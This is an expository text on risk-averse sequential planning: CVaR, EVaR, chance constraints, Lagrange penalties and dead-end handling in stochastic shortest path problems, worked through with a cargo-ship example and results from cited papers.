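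Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that for undiscounted total reward, a stationary policy, which prescribes the same action in a given state regardless of the date or history, can be optimal under either entropic risk or EVaR. Such a policy is easy to compute and check. With discounting, a stationary policy may no longer be optimal for entropic risk. Discounting shrinks later rewards, which has the same effect as lowering θ, so a planner becomes less risk-averse about the steps ahead as time passes. With EVaR, she also has to keep the θ that was best at the start, because recalculating it along the way could again lead her to abandon her plan.

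### Remembering the target or the tail level

An owner who prefers the CVaR of the total can still plan step by step if the captain keeps track of one more quantity. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, give a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that shows how. Written for payoffs, it is

CVaR_α(X) = the highest value, over all targets w, of w − (1/α) × E[max(w − X, 0)]

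The last term is the average shortfall below the target w. For any fixed w, the owner therefore only has to minimise an average, which she can do with dynamic programming. She repeats this for different values of w and keeps the best result.

In the storm example, a target of 0 is one of the best. Sheltering then has a shortfall of 50 coins and pressing on has an average shortfall of 40, so the captain presses on. He has no reason to change his mind as long as the target stays the same, but he needs to know what the vessel has already earned. If it had earned 60 coins, sheltering would leave him 10 above the target and pressing on would bring an average shortfall of 28, so he should shelter. Bäuerle and Ott published a method of this kind in 2011. It gives the right answer but has to plan for every combination of position and running total, and there can be very many of these.

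In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the tail level instead. Rigter and colleagues describe this as a game between the planner and an opponent who changes the probabilities. The opponent starts with a level y equal to α. At each step, he can multiply the probability of each next state by a factor ξ of at most 1/y, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. The level in that state then becomes y × ξ. With α = 0.1, he multiplies the chance of a storm by 10. The level in the storm becomes 1, so the captain should use the plain average there and press on, as the owner planned.

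This second method, which many later papers adopted, contains an error. Mirzanejad and colleagues warn that planning with discretized risk levels can lead to policies that aren't optimal for the CVaR of the total. In the method by Chow and colleagues, this can happen no matter how fine the discretization is.

To see why, suppose an owner uses a 50% CVaR. She can sell her cargo at home for 30 coins or send it abroad, where it is equally likely to arrive at port A or port B. At B it sells for 50 coins. At A the captain can accept 25 coins or take an even chance of 0 or 100.

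- If he always accepts 25, the worst half of cases are the arrivals at A, and the CVaR is 25.
- If he always flips the coin, the worst half consists of the lost flips, which are a quarter of all cases, and an equal share of arrivals at B. The average of 0 and 50 is again 25.
- Choosing between the two at random doesn't improve on 25 either.

The owner should therefore sell at home. But the method by Chow and colleagues values the trip abroad at 33⅓ coins and advises her to send the cargo. It lets the captain choose his action at A after the opponent has set the tail level there, so he can choose a suitable action for each level. In reality he has to commit to one way of acting, and that determines which cases make up the worst half. The mistake comes from reversing the order of these choices, so calculating more precisely can't correct it. The method with a fixed target avoids this reversal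 because the owner chooses both the target and the policy.

### Choosing among policies with the same tail

Many policies can share the best possible CVaR. Suppose the captain can sell his cargo in calm weather for a fixed 100 coins or for a market price that varies between 20 and 300 and averages 150. Even the lowest market price is better than any outcome in a storm, so the worst 10% of cases are the same under both choices and the CVaR is −40 either way. An owner who looks only at CVaR has no reason to prefer the market price, even though it brings in 50 more coins on average.

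The tail-level method leads to a poor choice here. The opponent gives calm weather a weight of zero, so the tail level there also falls to zero, and the captain then plans for the worst that could still happen and takes the fixed price. Rigter and colleagues realised that this caution achieves nothing, and proposed choosing the policy with the best average among those with the best CVaR. Kolobov and colleagues had earlier ranked policies in a similar way, first by goal probability and then by cost.

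Their algorithm works with costs, so the VaR is the cost at the edge of the worst cases. It has these steps:

1. Find a policy with the lowest CVaR by the tail-level method.
2. Run that policy many times in simulation to estimate its VaR.
3. For every state, work out the lowest total cost that the planner can still guarantee from there.
4. Follow the first policy until something happens to which the opponent gave zero weight.
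5. From then on, allow an action only if the cost so far, plus the most the planner might have to pay after taking it, is no more than the VaR. Among the allowed actions, choose those with the lowest average cost.

The change of policy in the last two steps can't make the tail worse, because it never produces a loss beyond the VaR. So a planner can be very cautious while a bad result is still possible, then take more risk once good luck has ruled it out.

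Rigter and colleagues tested this on four problems, with 20,000 simulated runs for each policy. In the first, a shop orders stock over ten periods without knowing the demand. In the second, a gambler starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. Each bet has a 70% chance of winning the stake, a 5% chance of winning ten times the stake and a 25% chance of losing it. In the third, a submarine with limited time can look for nearby treasure or for more valuable treasure further away. In the fourth, a driver crosses Los Angeles, with journey times based on data from 263 traffic sensors and noise added to imitate rare jams.

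Each cell below gives the average over the worst 2% of runs, followed by the average over all runs. The two cautious policies used α = 2%.

| Problem | Best average only | Best CVaR, then worst case | Best CVaR, then best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (profit) | −16; 164 | 14; 114 | 13; 150 |
| Gambler (final money) | 0; 42 | 5; 5 | 5; 5 |
| Submarine (cost) | 575; 315 | 502; 403 | 503; 352 |
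| Drive (minutes) | 316; 120 | 210; 167 | 211; 164 |

The new method raised the shop's average profit by about a third and left the tail practically unchanged. It hardly helped the driver, and at this level it didn't help the gambler at all, because the only way to protect the worst 2% of runs was never to bet. With α = 20%, both cautious methods left the gambler with about 8 units in his worst runs, but the new one raised his overall average from 17 to 24. After winning a jackpot, he could usually keep betting with no danger of falling into the worst 20%, whereas under the older method he stopped. The new method took 5% to 30% more computing time on three problems and about 150% more on the shop.

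Putting the tail strictly first can make the average much worse. The cautious driver's journey takes 44 minutes longer on average than that of a driver who minimises the average, in exchange for saving 105 minutes in the worst 2% of cases, and few commuters would accept that trade. Under this ordering, even the smallest gain in the tail justifies any loss in the average. A larger α softens the trade-off, and at 20% the average journey takes 133 minutes instead of 164. Rigter and colleagues prefer their ordering to a fixed limit on CVaR because a limit that is both achievable and strict enough can be hard to find, but their own results depend just as much on the choice of α.

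Rigter and colleagues may also have missed the best CVaR, since the first step of their algorithm relies on the faulty method. A later result for the shop supports this doubt. Mirzanejad and colleagues report a policy with a cost of 373 in the worst 2% of runs, compared with about 386 for Rigter and colleagues. That is a profit of 27 instead of 14, if the two versions of the problem are otherwise the same. Breaking ties by the average would still work with any correct way of finding the best CVaR.

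### Recent planning methods

Mirzanejad and colleagues want to score the whole plan with a wider range of measures than CVaR. In their example, a planner can give up some reward for protection, and the 10% CVaR is 7 with protection and −100 without it. They also score both plans by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, as Buchak's cautious worker did. The protected plan then scores 17.4 and the unprotected plan 13.4. This gap is much smaller than under CVaR, which leaves out the higher payoff that the unprotected plan brings in 90% of cases.

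To plan with such measures, one method ranks the possible totals from best to worst, cuts the ranking into slices of equal probability and stores only the average of each slice. Working backwards from the end, it combines the slices for each action, sorts them again and keeps the action with the best score. It then calculates the full distribution of totals for the resulting policy, tries changing single actions, and keeps a change only if the score of the whole plan improves. Using more slices makes the approximation finer but slows the calculation.

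The program also reports how far its policy could be from the best one. That figure is guaranteed only for the simplified problem with the slices, as Mirzanejad and colleagues acknowledge, so it can be misleading. For the gambler with α = 20%, the program found a policy of never betting, which leaves him with 5 units of money, and reported a gap of about 10^−14. But the same results table includes a policy by Rigter and colleagues that leaves him with about 8 units in his worst 20% of runs.

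They also tested the program on a small grid in which a traveller sometimes slips, and compared its results with published results from a learning method. The program did better at tail levels of 10% and above, with a median improvement in CVaR of between 5 and 10 points. It did worse by 4.4 points at the 5% level and by 0.6 points at the 1% level. These two levels matter most for rare catastrophes, and a handful of slices may describe such a thin tail poorly.

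Other researchers accept a nested measure because it is easier to compute. Pariente and Indelman apply a nested CVaR to problems in which the planner has to infer the true state from unreliable observations. Their programs simulate possible futures and score each action by its immediate cost plus the CVaR of what follows. The researchers tested two such programs against ordinary versions that minimise the average cost, with α = 10%, four seconds of computing per step and 200 runs for each. In a pursuit game, the nested CVaR of the cost fell from 15.1 to 12.5 with one program and from 26.0 to 16.3 with the other. In a navigation task where the traveller can locate itself well only in certain places, it fell from 25.7 to 16.7 and from 37.7 to 18.5. These reductions of 17% to 51% are in the measure that the new programs were built to improve, so they don't show how much the caution worsened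 average performance.

Pariente and Indelman also prove limits on the error that comes from simulating only some of the possible futures. The limits shrink as the program simulates more futures at each step, but they contain a sum with increasing powers of 1/α. For a plan of ten steps, that sum is 55 if the planner uses the plain average and about 1.2 billion if α is 10%. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the proof gives little assurance that they are small for long plans with a small α, which is the case of most interest here.

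*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of search for problems in which the planner can see the state. An ordinary tree search stores only the average result of each action, so it scores a certain 5 the same as a coin flip between 0 and 10. The paper's two programs store a distribution of results for each action. One sorts results into fixed bins, and the other keeps the results themselves and merges the closest ones when memory runs short. Both programs favor actions whose worst results have been relatively good, with a bonus for actions they have tried less often. That bonus is a form of optimism in learning, and here it helps the programs find cautious plans.

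Trinh and colleagues prove that the average error in the nested CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, so halving the error bound takes four times as many simulations. Using fixed bins or merging results adds more error, which grows as the tail gets thinner. On five test problems, including a short path beside a cliff and a maze with a guard, the new programs generally did better in the worst runs and had fewer catastrophes, while ordinary searches stayed competitive on average return. Trinh and colleagues measured the worst runs by total return, so the programs improved on a measure other than the nested CVaR they plan with.

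### Outcomes that nobody can reverse

A tail average doesn't distinguish between a recoverable loss and a permanent one. When applied to the total, every measure described here gives two plans the same score if their totals have the same distribution, even if the bad outcome is a poor season in one and a shipwreck in the other.

In an example by Santos and colleagues, a robot tries to spend its time as evenly as possible in three rooms, but moving between two of them may damage it beyond repair. A robot with a low θ takes the risk to see all three rooms, while one with a high θ moves back and forth between the two safe ones. The damage matters in this model only because it makes the robot spend its time less evenly. A working robot that spent the same share of its time parked in one room would get the same score as the broken one.

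Counting deliveries only partly avoids the problem. A vessel that sinks early loses all its later deliveries, but one that sinks on the last of 1,000 trips loses only one. CVaR can overlook even losses that happen much earlier. The short route's 5% CVaR of 25 deliveries depends only on roughly the first 52 trips, so it would still be 25 if the owner sank every surviving vessel on its 53rd trip. Breaking ties by the average, as Rigter and colleagues do, would rule out this plan, but it would still allow the captain to risk the ship after a good run if doing so raised the average number of deliveries.

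The owner could instead subtract a large penalty for sinking, but she would need to justify its size, as she would if she maximised expected value. The 5% CVaR also cannot distinguish between routes with a 5% or higher chance of sinking if she counts only whether the vessel sinks, scoring −1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each of those routes scores −1 because sinking accounts for all of the worst 5% of outcomes. Over 1,000 days, the long route has a 4.9% chance of sinking and scores −0.98. The short route has a 63% chance and scores −1, the same as a route with a 10% chance. With no time limit, every route scores −1, so this measure is no more useful than the probability of eventual failure.

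Entropic risk has no such ceiling, but it responds weakly to the chance of loss. When θ = 0.01, doubling the chance of the voyage's 1,000-coin loss from 1% to 2% lowers the value only from about −540 to −609 coins.

Risk measures can account for irreversibility if the model does. A nested measure with a long horizon counts everything a wreck would prevent, and a planner can add the crew's lives to the payoffs. But the measure receives only the totals, so it can't correct a model that leaves these things out. Trinh and colleagues reported the number of catastrophes separately from CVaR, and an owner who cares about sinking as such can similarly set a direct limit on its probability.

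## Limits on the probability of catastrophe

An owner who cares about sinking as such can decide how high a chance of it she will accept, reject every plan that exceeds it, and choose the plan with the best average from the rest. Planners call such a limit a chance constraint. The problem is to

maximise E[total payoff] subject to P(catastrophe within T steps) ≤ Δ

where T is the horizon and Δ is the highest acceptable probability. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in 1959, in the journal *Management Science*. In the 1970s, researchers in water management applied them to plans with many steps.

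Space engineers often state their safety requirements as a limit on the probability of failure. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Ground operators decided whether to correct each craft's course by checking whether its probability of landing safely was above a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so Δ was 9% and 4%. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram treated the landing and driving of a proposed rover as four successive decisions. They looked for the plan that required the least driving while keeping the probability of mission failure below a set bound.

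### The two routes with a 10% limit

Suppose the vessel's owner accepts at most a 10% chance of losing it over 1,000 days. The short route breaks this limit, with a 63% chance of loss, but the long route uses only about half of the allowance. She can therefore take the short route some of the time. If she takes it for s days and the long route for the rest, the limit requires

0.999^s × 0.9999^((1000 − s)/2) ≥ 0.9

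which holds for up to 58 days. The chance of loss is the same whenever she schedules those days, but the expected number of deliveries isn't:

| Plan for 1,000 days | Expected deliveries | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long route only | 488 | 4.9% |
| Short route for the first 58 days | 490 | 10.0% |
| Short route for the last 58 days | 514 | 10.0% |

A vessel that sinks in the last 58 days misses at most 58 deliveries, while one that sinks in the first 58 days misses more than 470. If the owner runs the extra risk at the start, she gains about three more deliveries but doubles the chance of loss.

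No limit on the risk of each trip leads to this plan, though such a limit would be simpler. A limit of 0.001 per trip allows the short route every day. Sharing the 10% equally among 500 trips gives a limit of 0.0002 per trip, which rules out the short route altogether. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a limit on the whole plan generally makes more sense over a finite horizon. But it is harder to work with, because the risk the owner can take on one trip depends on the risk she takes on all the others.

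### Putting a price on the catastrophe

One way round this difficulty is to replace the limit with a price. The owner subtracts λ deliveries from her score if the vessel sinks and then maximises

E[deliveries] − λ × P(loss)

For a fixed λ, she can find the best plan by working backwards from the last day, as with any expected value. She raises λ if the plan is too dangerous and lowers it if the plan leaves much of the allowance unused. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier.

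*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) gives the general condition for planning backwards in this way. The penalty must give the same result whether one applies it before or after averaging. A penalty proportional to the probability meets this condition, but one that is zero up to a probability of 10% and infinite above it doesn't.

The table shows the best plan at several prices:

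| Price of a sinking, in deliveries | Days on the short route, at the end | Expected deliveries | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 526 or more | 0 | 488 | 4.9% |
| 497 | 58 | 514 | 10% |
| 400 | 236 | 577 | 24% |
| 0 | 746 | 645 | 53% |

Lowering the penalty for sinking by a fifth, from 497 to 400, more than doubles the chance of loss. An owner who guessed the penalty would therefore have little idea how much risk she was accepting. Ono and colleagues also object to arbitrary penalties for this reason, noting that those responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit bound on the probability of failure. Their program searches for the right penalty automatically, typically in 10 to 30 rounds.

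### Dividing the allowance among the steps

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which the planner maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. A limit on average fuel use fits this form easily because fuel use adds up from step to step. A limit on the probability of failure is harder to fit, because a run in which a robot enters a forbidden area three times still counts as only one failed run.

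Planners often deal with this by using Boole's inequality. The probability of at least one of several events is no higher than the sum of their probabilities, so if the risks of the individual steps add up to at most Δ, the risk of the whole plan can't exceed Δ. The planner can then divide Δ among the steps, equally or unequally, which the engineering magazine Tech Briefs calls risk allocation. For example, the vessel's owner can allot 0.0001 to each of 474 long trips and 0.001 to each of 52 short ones, for a total of 0.0994.

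This plan allows 52 days on the short route instead of 58 and brings in about 511 deliveries instead of 514. It is slightly too cautious because the sum counts the hazard of later trips even if the vessel has already sunk. The true chance of loss is 9.5%.

Ono and colleagues report that if failures at different steps are independent, Boole's inequality overestimates the risk by an amount of the order of Δ², which matters little when Δ is small. But with a limit of 40%, the owner could use the short route for 484 days by the exact calculation and only 368 by Boole's inequality. Schmid and colleagues warn that the method is especially conservative over long horizons. It can also greatly overestimate the risk if failures tend to cluster, as they may when a robot strays into a forbidden area and stays there for many steps.

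Ono and colleagues' sum counts every step at which the system is in a forbidden state, so it overcounts most when the catastrophe is permanent. If a wreck were counted again for every later trip the vessel missed, the sum for the long route alone would be 12.3 over 500 trips, against an allowance of 0.1. The model should count only the trip on which the vessel sinks. If it also weights each trip's hazard by the probability that the vessel is still afloat, the sum equals the exact probability of loss and the owner doesn't need Boole's inequality.

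For failures that aren't permanent, Schmid and colleagues get an exact answer by adding one piece of memory, which records whether the run has been safe so far. After the first breach, nothing the planner does can make the run count as safe, so the best policy ignores the forbidden area from then on and only minimises cost. That is reasonable if all the harm comes from the first breach, but not if further breaches do more harm.

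Ono and colleagues combined both methods, using Boole's inequality to turn the limit into a sum and then penalizing that sum. They tested the program in simulations of path planning and of landings on Mars and the Moon. The Mars simulations used real terrain data and had four million possible states at each step. They report that the plans were nearly optimal and only slightly too cautious.

### Why the best policy may be random

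Suppose the owner must choose one route and keep to it for all 1,000 days. Under the 10% limit, she can't choose the short route outright, so she takes the long one and expects 488 deliveries. She could instead draw lots, taking the short route with probability 8.8% and the long one otherwise. Her overall chance of losing the vessel would then be 10%, and she would expect 500 deliveries.

Randomising helps because the available plans may leave part of the allowed probability of catastrophe unused, and a lottery between a safer plan and a riskier one can use it up exactly. Schmid and colleagues show that the best policy for their problem is a lottery between at most two plans, drawn once at the start. In an MDP with no such limit, a planner never needs to randomise, since a lottery can't have a better average result than the best plan in it.

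The lottery satisfies the limit only until the owner draws lots. If she draws the short route, the crew face a 63% chance of sinking. An owner who wants every crew to have at least a 90% chance of survival must consider only plans without a lottery. Ruling out lotteries often makes little difference if the plan has many steps. When she can switch routes, the 58-day plan has a 9.98% chance of sinking, just under her 10% limit.

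### A robot that may fail 5% of the time

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, limits the probability of failure in problems where the planner wants to reach a goal at the lowest cost but may end up in a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues' rule ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. Otsubo regards this rule as too cautious and considers every policy whose probability of missing the goal is at most ε.

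In the test problem, a simulated robot crosses a walled square with two obstacles. It moves at constant speed and can turn by up to 60 degrees every tenth of a second, with a random error of up to 15 degrees. Any collision ends the run. Passing the first obstacle on the left is a quicker way to the goal, but the gap there is half as wide as the one on the right.

Under the policies with the lowest failure probability, the robot usually took the wide gap. It collided about 10 times in 100,000 runs, and the average cost of a successful run was 19.3. With ε set at 5%, the robot took the narrow gap more often. The average cost of a successful run fell to 16.1, but collisions rose to about 3,000.

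That is a failure rate of 3%, well below the limit. Much of the difference probably comes from an approximation. To make the problem solvable, Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted count of the steps the robot spends away from the goal. Even a successful run includes such steps, and at the setting Otsubo used, a successful run of 16 steps adds about 1.6 percentage points to the estimate. The approximation never understates the failure probability, so the limit still holds in the model, but the planner can't take as much risk as the limit allows.

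### Spending the allowance on small gains

The robot saved only about 100 units of cost for every extra collision, roughly the cost of five or six cautious runs. If a collision destroys the robot, that is probably a poor trade. But a 5% limit doesn't rule it out, because all risks below the limit are equally acceptable under this criterion. The vessel's owner faces a similar trade. Those last 58 days on the short route bring 26 more deliveries and raise the chance of loss by 5.1 percentage points, or about 510 deliveries for each extra vessel lost. If she thinks the ship and crew are worth more than that, she should stay on the long route, even though her limit allows the short one.

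She could find this out from the price λ. Its value of 497 deliveries means that loosening the limit slightly would gain her roughly 497 deliveries per extra ship lost. If that seems too few for a ship, her limit is too loose. She can also use a limit and a price together, so that the price determines how much risk is worthwhile and the limit applies only when the price would allow too much. The British rules on nuclear waste similarly combined a limit with a duty to look for further reductions.

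A limit can also be too strict. With Δ at 10%, the owner must refuse a plan with a 10.1% chance of loss, however many deliveries it would bring. She can avoid this by finding the best plan for each of several limits, as in the table of prices, before choosing one. But she is then weighing deliveries against the chance of loss directly instead of relying on a preset limit to choose the plan.

Some risks may not be open to this kind of trade-off. If the crew have agreed to sail on condition that their chance of death stays below 10%, extra deliveries for the owner don't justify exceeding that limit. A chance constraint suits such a promise better than a penalty for catastrophe does.

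### How bad the catastrophe is

A limit on the probability of failure treats all failures alike. Running aground near a harbour counts the same as sinking with the loss of everyone aboard, so a planner who has reached the limit might accept a higher risk of sinking in exchange for an equal reduction in the risk of running aground. The simplest remedy is to set a separate, stricter limit for the worse event.

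The payoff can also account for the severity of a failure. In a second version of Otsubo's test, the penalty for hitting the wall rose from 1 to 100 for each step afterwards, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle stayed at 1. Of the two policies with a 5% limit, the one that ignored penalties from failed runs hit the wall 264 times. The one that counted them never hit the wall but hit obstacles 3,083 times, so the total number of failures was nearly the same.

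Another option is to limit a measure that depends on severity, such as CVaR, the average payoff in the worst cases. If the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is at least 254 deliveries, the chance of making fewer than 254 can't be more than 5%. A limit on CVaR therefore also limits the probability, though often loosely. For example, the long route has a 5% CVaR of 254 deliveries, but its true chance of making fewer is about 2.5%. Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro studied such approximations in 2006 because they can be much easier to compute than the chance constraints they replace.

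*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) applies risk measures both to the objective that the planner minimises and to the constraints on the plan, which may limit fuel or energy use. The measures are nested, so caution can build up over a long plan.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR to a planner that can't observe the true state. Suppose a captain in fog thinks there is a 5% chance that his present course will take him over a reef, at a cost of 100, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The average cost is 5. The reef accounts for half of the worst 10% of possibilities, so the average cost over that 10%, which is the 10% CVaR, is 50. The planner uses 50 as the cost of this step and adds up the costs of the steps in the plan as usual. Existing planning programs can therefore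 use the method by changing only how they calculate the cost.

Pariente and Indelman claim a formal connection between this method and chance constraints. The connection is easy to see when the harm either happens or doesn't. If the probability of the reef is p, the charge at a 10% tail level is 100 × p/0.1 until p reaches 10%, so keeping the charge below 50 is the same as keeping p below 5% at that step. A chance constraint needs a fixed line between safe and dangerous states, whereas this charge also rises with the cost of the harm. But the method adds up the charges instead of capping them, so it doesn't guarantee any limit on the chance of catastrophe over the whole plan.

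They tested the method by adding it to two existing programs, with 500 runs of each on four problems. In a pursuit game, each step in a danger zone had a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 90, which averages to zero. Because entering the zone didn't lower the expected score, the ordinary programs didn't avoid it. They spent an average of 2.4 and 4.0 steps per run there, compared with 0.14 and 0.04 for the cautious versions. All four programs reached the goal in every run.

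In another problem, the robot had to push an object past an obstacle. The cautious programs reduced collisions from about 2.8 to 1.7 per run, but they reached the goal in only 27% to 33% of runs, compared with 64% to 68% for the ordinary programs. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the 10% tail level and expect the robot to lose less progress at a higher level. They also note that the method can underestimate the risk of the whole plan if high costs at different steps tend to occur together.

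### When there is no time limit

The same limit can be lax over a short horizon and impossible to meet over a long one. Over 100 days, a 10% limit allows the owner to take the short route throughout. Over 10,000 days, it rules out taking even the long route throughout, which has a 39% chance of loss. She could make at most 1,053 long trips, over 2,106 days, and would then have to keep the vessel in port for good. If the vessel could also sink in port, and the hazard there never fell below some positive number, no plan would satisfy any limit below 100% over an unlimited time.

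An owner who can keep making the vessel safer may still be able to meet the limit. She could allow a 5% risk in the first 1,000 days, 2.5% in the next 1,000, and keep halving it every 1,000 days, so the total risk never exceeds 10%.

Schmid and colleagues note that engineers often use a limit per step when the horizon is infinite. Such a limit doesn't guarantee eventual survival, but it can still separate good policies from bad ones. For example, a limit of 0.0005 per trip rules out the short route and allows the long one. A planner can also require a guaranteed probability of reaching each next goal, which may be achievable even if eventual failure is certain.

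The limit could also be a rolling one, under which the chance of loss over the next 1,000 days must never exceed 10%. If the owner makes a new plan every day, she will always take the long route, because each plan leaves the short route for its last 58 days and those days never arrive. In other problems the danger may lie in the first steps, and an allowance renewed every day would then let her keep taking new risks indefinitely.

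### Changing the plan partway

Even with a fixed end date, the owner needs a rule for how much risk she may take once part of the plan is behind her. Suppose the vessel is still afloat after 942 days on the long route. The chance of sinking by then was 4.6%. If she now allowed herself a new 10% for the last 58 days, the risk of the whole plan could reach 14%. The consistent rule is

remaining allowance = (Δ − r)/(1 − r)

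where r is the probability, judged from the start, that the vessel would have sunk by now. This gives (0.10 − 0.046)/0.954, or about 5.7%, which is just enough for 58 days on the short route. She divides by 1 − r because the remaining risk matters only if the vessel has survived.

The rule becomes harder to accept when the plan depends on events. Suppose a storm comes on one voyage in ten, and pressing on through it sinks the vessel 20% of the time. Before departure, the chance of loss from pressing on is 2%, which is within a limit of 5%. Once the storm has come, the chance is 20%. If the owner applied the 5% limit again at that point, she would order the captain to shelter, reversing the original plan as with CVaR. To be consistent, she would have to let him run a risk of up to 50% in a storm, provided that calm voyages were safe.

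Schmid and colleagues say that such policies may be "controversial" in many applications. In a situation where every safe action has serious drawbacks, the best policy may choose an action that is likely to cause a disaster, because the risk in other situations is low enough to keep the overall probability within the limit. The owner can prevent this by adding a second limit, on the risk in any one situation, though she would then have to give up some deliveries.

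Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, extend this kind of accounting to planners who can't observe the true state. They derive the "execution risk", the chance of breaking a safety constraint from the present point onwards, and use it to search for plans that stay within the limit.

Using the penalty λ is a simpler way to stay consistent. Once the owner has found the penalty that fits her limit, she can tell the captain to count a sinking as a loss of 497 deliveries and to maximise the expected score from wherever he is. He doesn't need to know how much of the allowance is left, and he will have no reason to depart from the original plan unless two actions are tied. If the hazards differ from those she assumed, however, the same penalty will no longer produce a 10% chance of loss, and she will have to recalculate it.

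## Reaching one goal when failure cannot be ruled out

Many plans have a single goal, such as getting a parcel across a mountain range, and the planner wants to reach it as cheaply as possible. Computer scientists call this a stochastic shortest path problem. The usual method minimises the expected total cost until arrival, which works only if at least one policy is certain to reach the goal.

Suppose every day on the road costs 1 coin, and one route takes 10 days but leads to a dead end 1% of the time. A courier at a dead end never arrives, so in this model he keeps paying forever, which makes the route's expected cost infinite. A route that leads to a dead end 60% of the time also has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't use expected cost to tell which of the two is better.

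If some route is certain to reach the destination, the method does give an answer, but it is extreme. The courier would choose a ten-year walk on a safe road over a ten-day road with a one-in-a-million chance of a dead end. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld proposed two ways to include failure in the calculation, one with a finite penalty and the other with an infinite one.

### A finite price

In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get her there in time but is very expensive. An airline flight is much cheaper, but she has to change planes, and if she misses the connection she misses the concert. Failure costs her only the price of the ticket, so she should probably take the airline.

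Let D be the price of failure. Suppose the jet costs 5,000 coins and never fails, while the airline costs 300 and fails 20% of the time. The airline's expected cost is 300 + 0.2 × D. She should hire the jet if D is above 23,500 coins, take the airline if D is between 375 and 23,500, and stay at home if D is below 375.

The simplest way to use D is to charge it whenever the planner enters a dead end, but this can give odd results. Suppose D is 100, and in some state the only action costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal. The expected cost from there is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so a state with some hope of success looks slightly worse than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the planner pay D and give up at any point. The lowest expected cost J(s) from a state s then satisfies a capped Bellman equation:

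J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

C(s, a) is the cost of action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Because giving up is always available and ends the process, no state costs more than D. Standard planning programs can therefore solve the problem with little change.

When failure carries a penalty D, the probability of success affects the planner's choice only through expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure route that costs 3 and a risky one that costs 1 but fails half the time. If D is 4, the risky route has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the planner ranks it equal to the route that always succeeds.

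In general, two plans tie when D equals the difference in their expected costs, before any penalty, divided by the difference in their chances of success. Here that is (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 4. If the goal is to keep the vessel afloat for 1,000 days and the cost is the deliveries forgone, the formula gives 144/0.584, the earlier figure of about 247 deliveries. The owner prefers the long route when D is above this figure.

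### An infinite price

Some planners, such as the climbers on Everest, won't assign any finite penalty to failure. For them, Kolobov and colleagues propose the two-stage rule from earlier, which first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and then minimizes the expected cost of successful runs.

The first stage calculates P*(s), the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each state. It is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end. Everywhere else,

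P*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′)

The second stage considers only the actions that achieve this maximum, and needs to know what happens in the runs that succeed. Suppose the planner takes one of these actions, a, in state s and goes on to reach the goal. The probability that the action led to s′ is the probability of moving to s′ and then succeeding, divided by the probability of succeeding from s:

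T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

These new probabilities add up to 1, because P*(s) is the sum of the terms T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′). Dead ends get a new probability of zero, since P* is zero there. The planner can now minimise expected cost as usual, using the new probabilities in place of the old ones.

Suppose a day's climb from a camp can end in three places:

| After one day | True probability | Chance of the summit from there | Probability among successful climbs |
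|---|---|---|---|
| On a ridge | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| In a gully | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Dead after a fall | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The chance of reaching the summit from the camp is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. If a successful climb takes another two days from the ridge or five from the gully, the expected time is 1 + 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 5, or about 3.5 days. Leaving out only the parties that fall on the first day would give 4 days, because a third of the remaining parties are in the gully. The new probabilities reduce the gully's weight to 0.18 because parties there often fail later.

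This calculation is optimistic because it estimates the time the climb will take as if the climb will succeed. The optimism doesn't lower the party's chance of success, because the first stage has already fixed that chance using the true probabilities. But 3.5 days is a poor forecast for a party leaving the camp, since 34% of such parties never reach the summit.

### When a large price is as good as an infinite one

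Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a finite threshold for D, above which the best policies are the same as when the penalty is infinite. In the example with the sure route and the coin flip, the threshold is 4. For the vessel's owner, if she can switch routes, it is about 526 deliveries, and from that penalty upward her best plan is to take the long route throughout.

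The threshold exists because a problem with finitely many states has a smallest gap between the best chance of success and the next best. Once D is large enough, no saving in cost can make up for that gap. But if the gap is tiny, the threshold can be enormous, and Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find it in advance. They suggest that a planner can usually guess a large enough D by looking at the problem.

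In tests on 21 planning-competition problems, most with unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was also right for an infinite penalty. Solving with this penalty was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of no more than 1.5.

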